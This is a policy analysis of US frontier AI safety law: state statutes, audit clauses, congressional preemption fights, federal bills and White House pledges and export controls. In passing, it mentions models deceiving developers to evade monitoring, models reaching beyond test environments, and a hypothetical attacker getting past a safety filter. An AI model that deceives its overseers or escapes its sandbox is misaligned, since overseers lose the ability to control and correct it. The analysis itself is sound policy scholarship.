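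The whistleblower provisions in the California and Illinois laws apply only to a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees can take concerns to the Attorney General and can use an anonymous channel that every large developer must run. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem has to rely on general employment law. Illinois addressed this by amending its general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith.

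The wait between signature and compliance was 94 days for SB 53 and has grown since. New York's act will take effect 378 days after Hochul first signed it, and the last of Illinois's duties will begin 544 days after Pritzker's signature. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, it will double about four times during the Illinois wait. The delay hardly matters for the framework duty, because large developers already have to publish frameworks under SB 53. It matters more for the audit, which no other state requires.

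### From mass harm to a civil penalty

To illustrate how the five steps from principle to duty apply when something goes wrong, suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The value at stake is preventing mass harm, which SB 53 translates into a threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

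The company has to publish a framework for managing that risk. In it, the company says it will test every model for expert-level help with dangerous pathogens, and will not release a model that scores above a set threshold without a filter that blocks such requests. This model scores above the threshold, so the company releases it with the filter and publishes a summary of the test results. Months later, an attacker gets past the filter and uses the model's advice to release a pathogen that kills 60 people. The company must report this to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

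If the filter was in place as promised, and the company's statements were honest and its reports on time, it complied with SB 53 and owes no penalty under it, despite the 60 deaths. If the company released the model without the filter, it broke its own framework, and the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for that violation, or 0.05% of its annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a court could also have considered whether the company had taken reasonable care, whatever its protocol promised. A violation that caused the deaths could have cost up to $15 million in penalties, plus damages.

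The victims' families could still sue under ordinary law, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties intact. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, proposed to shield developers from liability for critical harms if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

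The 50-death threshold also matters less for reporting than for planning. All three laws require a report if a developer loses control of a model and even one person is hurt. They also require one, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. So regulators should hear about some failures well before they cause enough harm to count as a catastrophe.

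### The history of the audit clause

Mandatory third-party evaluation has had a more complicated history than any other provision in these laws. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required yearly compliance audits from January 2026 and let the Attorney General read the full reports on request.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as introduced in March 2025, listed an audit report among the documents a developer could redact and contained a section on employees' rights. The version that the legislature passed in June omitted both the audit report and the employee section. Later accounts date the audit's removal too late. CSIS describes the audit duty as removed in the signed text, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York passed an audit requirement and then quietly removed it under heavy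 industry influence. The drafts suggest that legislators had dropped both provisions before the bill reached Governor Hochul. She can be held responsible for the weaker penalties and the missing ban on risky releases, but probably not for the missing audit.

California's SB 53 originally had no audit requirement. Legislators added one in July 2025, a month after the governor's experts had proposed outside evaluation, and removed it before passing the bill in September. CSIS links the removals in both states to industry opposition but does not name the companies that asked for them.

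Illinois kept its audit clause, and the positions of the different parties are better documented there. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency led to amendments. The changes clarified who could act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. These requests were to adjust the audit, which suggests that Anthropic had accepted the principle. The NYU centre reports that the technology lobby fought the bill fiercely, but without Anthropic and OpenAI. This division in the industry may be the main reason the clause survived, though bipartisan sponsors and a willing governor must have helped.

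Parts of the Illinois clause closely follow the wording of SB 1047, including the requirement to assess a company's internal controls and the senior staff in charge of them. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. CSIS worries that penalties could deter small independent evaluators from taking on the work, but the enacted penalty clause applies only to large developers.

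The audit is weaker in other ways. The auditor checks compliance with the act, which largely means compliance with the developer's own framework, so a company that faithfully followed a poor framework could pass. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can require it to read documents on the company's premises without taking notes. The developer can also redact the report before the state sees it, whereas SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General the full version. The first compulsory audits will begin in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required.

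### Whether only the modest bills could pass

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals "failed to gain traction", while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This is broadly right. None of the newer bills CSIS compared in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revives the shutdown requirement, and both SB 53 and New York's amendment include findings that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

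But it is misleading as an account of what legislators would accept. The California Senate first approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a wider margin than SB 53 received in its final vote there. The comparison is rough because the votes came at different stages, but it gives no sign that senators found the strict bill hard to support. New York's legislature also passed a ban on risky releases. In both states the governor stopped or rewrote the bill, so a company that fails to persuade legislators can still stop or change a bill by persuading the governor.

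Industry practice also doesn't fully predict which provisions survived. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had pledged to hold back models that posed unacceptable risks, and Anthropic restricted its own Mythos model. New York still dropped a ban on releasing such models, even though it would have matched what the companies said they did. Unlike the companies' pledges, a ban could let a court overrule a developer's judgement about which risks are unreasonable. The enacted laws, including Illinois's, leave that judgement with the developer.

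Any pattern here rests on very few cases, and they are far from independent. CSIS notes that state lawmakers coordinated with one another, and suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on later bills. A light approach also did not guarantee quick passage. Massachusetts's S. 2630, which takes the same light approach as California's law, was still pending when CSIS completed its analysis in June 2026, as was a stricter bill in Michigan.

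Supporters can reasonably defend this incremental approach because disclosure rules produce evidence before anyone knows which safety test is right. SB 53's findings likewise state that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across developers, and present compulsory disclosure as a way to give government timely and accurate information. Shared definitions also make each further law cheaper to comply with. A provision that fails in one state can return in another, as the audit provision did in Illinois twenty-one months after the veto.

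The less favourable reading is that the states have settled on a lowest common denominator. CSIS uses nearly the same phrase for the measures with the widest support, and cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management, in which the best developer scored 34%. If existing practice is that weak, a law that makes companies publish and follow it will not make them much safer. New York is the strongest evidence for this view. Its legislature had passed a tougher bill, but once California's lighter text existed, Hochul and the legislature replaced the bill with that text.

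On the evidence so far, the laws are a reasonable first step, but legislators may not build on them. Passing laws in steps works only if legislators use what they learn, and the official reports meant to inform them come slowly. California's first annual summary of safety incidents is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by 2029. By then, companies will have released several generations of models, and a federal law could have overridden all three statutes.

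## Why the US Congress has not passed a frontier AI law

A federal law could replace the state statutes or add to them. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). No bill regulating frontier models had become law by early December. One reason is that congressional procedure gives a small number of people many chances to stop a bill. The other is a dispute over preemption.

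### Where AI bills have stopped

A bill normally has to get through a committee in each chamber, pass both chambers in identical form and then be signed by the president. Frontier AI bills have stalled well before reaching the president.

A committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a vote on a bill, so most sponsors depend on the chair's priorities. The best-known House proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Both are prominent on the commerce subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* points out that neither has a leadership role on the full committee. In the Senate, several committees can claim jurisdiction over AI. The Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, has done much of the work on preemption. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican,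 planned to use a Homeland Security subcommittee to investigate OpenAI's part in the July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Committee approval does not guarantee a vote, because the majority party's leaders control the House schedule. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A crowded calendar is probably not the only reason, since the leaders made time for an AI-related bill on how utilities charge data centres for new power, which the House passed on 16 September.

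Passing a bill is harder still in the Senate, where sixty of the hundred members must normally agree to end debate on a contested bill before it can pass. Senators can skip the debate by unanimous consent, but then a single objection can stop the bill. The majority leader also has great influence over which bills reach the floor. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. The majority leader, John Thune, was by then negotiating a different bill with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited people who called it the only option with a chance before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it within a week. Five days later, Roll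 Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was still no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. His opposition matters because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

Bills also run out of time. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not passed by the end has to be reintroduced in the next one. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

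Congress lost some time in 2023, when Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, organised off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who objected at the time, call this a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They are right that private meetings leave the public with little to examine. But open meetings might not have produced a law either, since Congress has discussed AI widely in public in 2026 and still has not passed one.

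### Preemption from the moratorium to the December bills

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A budget bill was attractive because the Senate can pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation. But the Senate's Byrd rule requires every provision in such a bill to directly concern the budget, and a ban on state laws does not obviously do so. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described how the Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. In a later version, states that wanted a share of a new $500 million AI fund had to pause their AI rules. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, accepted the provision on 21 June, CFO Dive reported.

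Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. Blackburn backed out during the voting session, and senators removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. That margin, which opponents of preemption have cited ever since, overstates their strength, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had failed. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported his claim that the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. He had an interest in thinking so, but the vote came after the deal collapsed and is poor evidence of how many senators would have backed it.

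By September 2025 Cruz was calling the moratorium "not at all dead", as Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* reported. That autumn its supporters tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In a November letter, Sen. Markey's office urged Senate Democrats to oppose the entire bill if it included the provision. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

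Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked White House advisers to draft a national law that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so he could only threaten the states unless courts or Congress agreed to block their laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state laws that unduly burdened AI, but spare general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection.

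Until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, proposals to stop the states from regulating frontier models had offered almost no federal regulation in return. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks. On 4 June Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks. The draft would also give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a basis in statute.

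Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption of state law made it harmful on balance. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could preempt three state laws on frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the draft broader than those laws in some respects, since it did not require a catastrophe to come from a single incident, or a reportable incident to involve actual harm. But its definition of a reportable incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The state laws include these cases, so preempting them would have removed that coverage.

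State legislators wrote to Congress opposing the draft within the month, as StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reported. The sponsors partly retreated, and on 23 July they introduced only the frontier sections, as the FRONTIER Act. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explained that it would override new state laws on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally leave states their authority over how people deploy and use AI.

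Proposals to preempt state AI laws continued into the autumn. The Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden those laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A confidential draft bill that Anthropic took to lawmakers would also have overridden some state laws, according to a Politico report relayed in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). By 4 December, however, the three main frontier bills before Congress all left stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

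Winning both chambers in November probably helped the Democrats drop preemption from the revised FRONTIER Act, since they no longer had to offer it to a Republican majority. That change may be why Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the bill, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

### The arguments over a single national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that because a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, fifty sets of rules would multiply the paperwork without making the model safer. They also argue that the strictest state could in effect set policy for the country. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that one purpose of the July bill is to avoid such a patchwork. Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group writing for a coalition, adds that temporary preemption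 would protect startups and give Congress room to design a balanced framework while existing laws continue to apply.

The patchwork argument is so far weak for frontier safety, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, and a company can meet all three incident-reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. The concern for startups is also weak here, because the main duties fall only on large developers. Both arguments apply better to state laws on AI products in general, or to frontier laws if the states' versions diverge.

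Opponents of preemption mostly accept that a national standard would be useful, but they object to giving up state protections for a weaker one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in a story carried by ArcaMax, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) compares broad preemption to Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and urges senators not to create "a new shield for Big Tech". When the Senate removed the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, California state senator Josh Becker told The Markup that states needed flexibility "in the absence of a strong federal standard" (*State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025).

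The case for a federal standard is separate from the case for preemption. A federal agency can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hire specialists whom few states could afford, but it can do both while state laws remain in force. Preemption would add uniformity, which would matter most if the federal government approved a model and a state then banned it. No state law has yet created such a conflict.

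A three-year limit makes preemption less risky, but at the 131-day rate, METR's time horizon would double about eight times before the states recovered their powers. Another difficulty is the boundary between development and deployment, which American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists among the draft's open questions. If a state required a biological weapons test before a company could offer a chatbot to its residents, the state could call that a rule about deployment, while the company could argue that it governs how developers build and test the model. The two might spend most of the three years in court.

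Some participants oppose binding federal standards, either entirely or for now. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* described Cruz's own framework, published in September 2025, as "a light-touch regulatory strategy". The framework's first bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let developers test and launch products "without being held back by outdated or inflexible federal rules". Americans for Prosperity warns against fixing a permanent outcome "before the technology and its uses are fully understood". In June 2026, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* reported that the White House was sceptical of any approach that placed strict requirements on companies.

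The worry that rules will become outdated is a much weaker objection to a duty to report incidents or admit an outside evaluator than to a rule that names a particular test. Cruz's position also seems to have changed. A year after publishing the framework, he was negotiating a Senate safety bill with Klobuchar and Thune.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

All three December proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. The table follows Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

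| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal requirements | No binding safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
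| How the government can stop a model | By blocking a dangerous one | By withholding approval | By order of the Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The bills differ most in what happens when the regulator is slow. MONITOR is a licensing system, which keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, so an understaffed agency would delay companies. If a bill instead gives the regulator a power to block, a model can be released unless the regulator objects, and an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through. Licensing is safer if the harm is irreversible, but it gives companies a strong reason to complain about delays and gives the agency a reason to approve models it has barely examined.

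Schiff had explained his reasoning in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that only legislation could require every company to have them. His bill and FRONTIER both leave the testing to outside organisations, so the government would not have to hire all the testers itself. SAFE relies on public employees, who would have no commercial interest in a favourable result, but the government would need to recruit many more of them, competing for them with the companies they would inspect.

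SAFE would also cover models before a company uses them internally. A rule that applies only at public release misses the period when a developer's own staff are already running a new model, perhaps to write code or do research. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. This power would be very strong, and it would be hard to use fairly because evaluators still disagree about how to measure such growth.

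SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a company's agents broke out of a test and attacked another firm's computers, the victim would not have to show that the developer had violated its own safety framework. That is a much larger change than the states' civil penalties, which go to the government and depend on a breach of the statute. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs also promises penalties for violations and describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

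The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, those measures would take effect on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office. A duty to report incidents could start much sooner, as California's did.

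### What the next Congress can change

The present Congress has only a month left, so the three proposals are best understood as opening positions for the next one. Democrats will then control Congress, which will remove some of the old obstacles because they will chair the committees and decide which bills reach the floor. They also have a reason to act, since more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite.

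Senate Democrats are already arguing about how to move quickly on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). In a letter of 19 November, Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) complained that the Senate was acting too slowly and proposed a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, wants a joint committee of both chambers, mandatory independent evaluation, and liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026). A specialist committee could build expertise that members now lack. But both senators would keep the existing committees working on AI, so unless the new committee could send its own bills to the floor, it would add hearings without shortening the process for passing a bill.

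The harder problem is getting enough votes. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. They would then need at least four Republican votes to end debate on a bill and eleven to override a veto. Democrats could change the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but that would not help them override a veto. Reconciliation would not help much either, because safety duties for private companies have even less to do with the budget than the moratorium did.

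A frontier law in 2027 will therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes, and the concession many Republicans have wanted most is preemption. Maloy is a partial exception, as she supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". If few other Republicans share her view, Democrats may have to choose between a national law that overrides some state protections and no national law.

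## How the White House has used pledges and orders in place of a statute

A president can ask AI companies for promises, instruct federal agencies, or use powers granted by older statutes, all without needing sixty votes in the Senate. Two administrations have relied on these methods for frontier AI since 2023. These methods work quickly, in one case within hours, but most of the resulting commitments carry no penalty if broken, and the government has kept some of the rules secret.

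### Pledges and testing agreements before 2026

The Biden administration negotiated its first pledges in July 2023 with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The companies promised to test models with outside help before release, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks, publicly report what their models could do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. None of the companies committed to a particular test or to a test result that would stop a release.

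The commitments that Britain and South Korea secured at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more precise. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. It also promised to publish its framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. CSIS thinks the text probably came out of repeated negotiation with the companies in the weeks before Seoul, and counts it among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compares. Companies could more easily promise to stop at a threshold because they would choose it themselves.

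CAISI's testing agreements give the government more than a promise, because CAISI staff can examine a model directly. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. But the agreements do not give CAISI the power to stop a release if it finds a problem. CAISI may also struggle to keep up with new releases. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites an observation by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, that companies had recently released six models within three months.

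### The June order

Anthropic chose to restrict the release of Mythos in April 2026, but the model's ability to find software flaws still alarmed the White House. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which such models would be released after being "proven safe". In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that leading AI companies were cooperating voluntarily with the White House, partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

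The companies, or at least people who shared their concerns, also influenced the order. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May that contemplated a 90-day window for government access before release. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had called Trump that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies in their race with China.

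Trump signed a version with a shorter window on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides using classified tests. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before the public does.

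Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system anyway without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The order does not cite an existing statute.

The order's tests concern only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered merely because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The order names no role for CAISI, which holds the testing agreements, and the Commerce Department declined to tell Axios why. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) nonetheless argues that the order is a foundation for mandatory rules, because it has the government build a benchmark for dangerous capability. The benchmark is a real contribution,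 but because it is classified, legislators will find it harder to build on than a public one.

### The export-control directive

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used an existing statute to direct Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

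The directive was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

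Both grounds are open to challenge. Mayer Brown finds that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

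The factual basis was also unclear. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. It also said that the US government had helped test the safeguards before the launch, so cooperating with voluntary testing had not protected it from a recall.

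On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The restrictions had lasted eighteen days, and their removal may leave the courts with little to decide.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The German broadcaster DW reports that the department could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments. The trade publication GovConWire lists pre-release access and evaluation among those commitments. These are still promises, but Anthropic has a much stronger reason than usual to keep them because the government has already shown that it can take the models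 offline.

### How far the government now clears releases

While Anthropic's models were restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June by releasing a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI confirmed it was acting at the government's request and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

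*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing and that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the system as involuntary pre-approval.

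In June 2026, officials decided when the public could use the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Only Anthropic was under a legal order, which required a licence for foreign access, not approval for general release. OpenAI agreed to a request, calling compliance "the strongest path to broader availability". That fits the think tank's theory that OpenAI feared the same treatment as Anthropic, though it might also have wanted good relations with a government that buys its products. Two cases in one month are strong evidence that the government can delay a release when it is worried, but much weaker evidence that every frontier model now needs permission.

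The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, whereas a proper licensing system would at least tell companies the criteria, the time limit and how to appeal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. While a model is under review, its developer would have to limit its own employees' access to it, store it securely and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, so the review may not cover earlier use inside the company.

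The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is an odd gap, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies the way it can switch off a closed model.

The White House went over the framework with invited companies, but Fortune (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). Keeping the tests secret is defensible, since a developer might otherwise train a model to pass them. It is much harder to justify keeping a company from knowing whether the framework covers it or how long a review can last.

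### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

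1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives the teams' and auditors' reports.

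The concern about models breaking into systems came from incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed, in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on dates. The table uses the White House's list, as Stan reports it.

| Part of the accord | What each company will do | Date |
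|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for them in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

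A company could meet all of these dates without completing an audit, because the companies have set no date for finishing one. The board meeting is only an aim, and there is no penalty for missing a date. The signatories have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the American outlet Semafor. The Seoul signatories promised to hold back a model whose risks they could not control, but none of this accord's four layers includes such a promise.

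The task force does not plan to fill these gaps with rules, at least for now. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or regulations at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and one of its leaders is building a system for companies to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The leaders have told companies that "delayed notification" will "not be tolerated". Companies have no federal duty to notify anyone, so enforcing this demand depends on which other powers the government is willing to use, such as export controls.

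### How a pledge can gain legal force

Consumer-protection law already covers some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose public statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

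The Facebook case also shows a limit of this route, because the large penalty came seven years later, only after the company had broken an order. Safety pledges are also harder to enforce than privacy promises. A customer who pays for help with spreadsheets may not have chosen the product because of its maker's policy on biological weapons, so the FTC might struggle to show that the promise mattered. A company that says only that it "aims" to hold a board meeting has not deceived anyone if it intended to hold one and the meeting never happens.

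The government can also put safety requirements into its purchasing contracts, which courts will enforce without any new statute. But a contract can contain only what both sides accept, and the buyer may want fewer limits than the seller does. In February 2026, for example, the Defense Department and Anthropic clashed over the use of Anthropic's models on classified systems. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that the company refused to remove protections from its technology despite pressure to do so.

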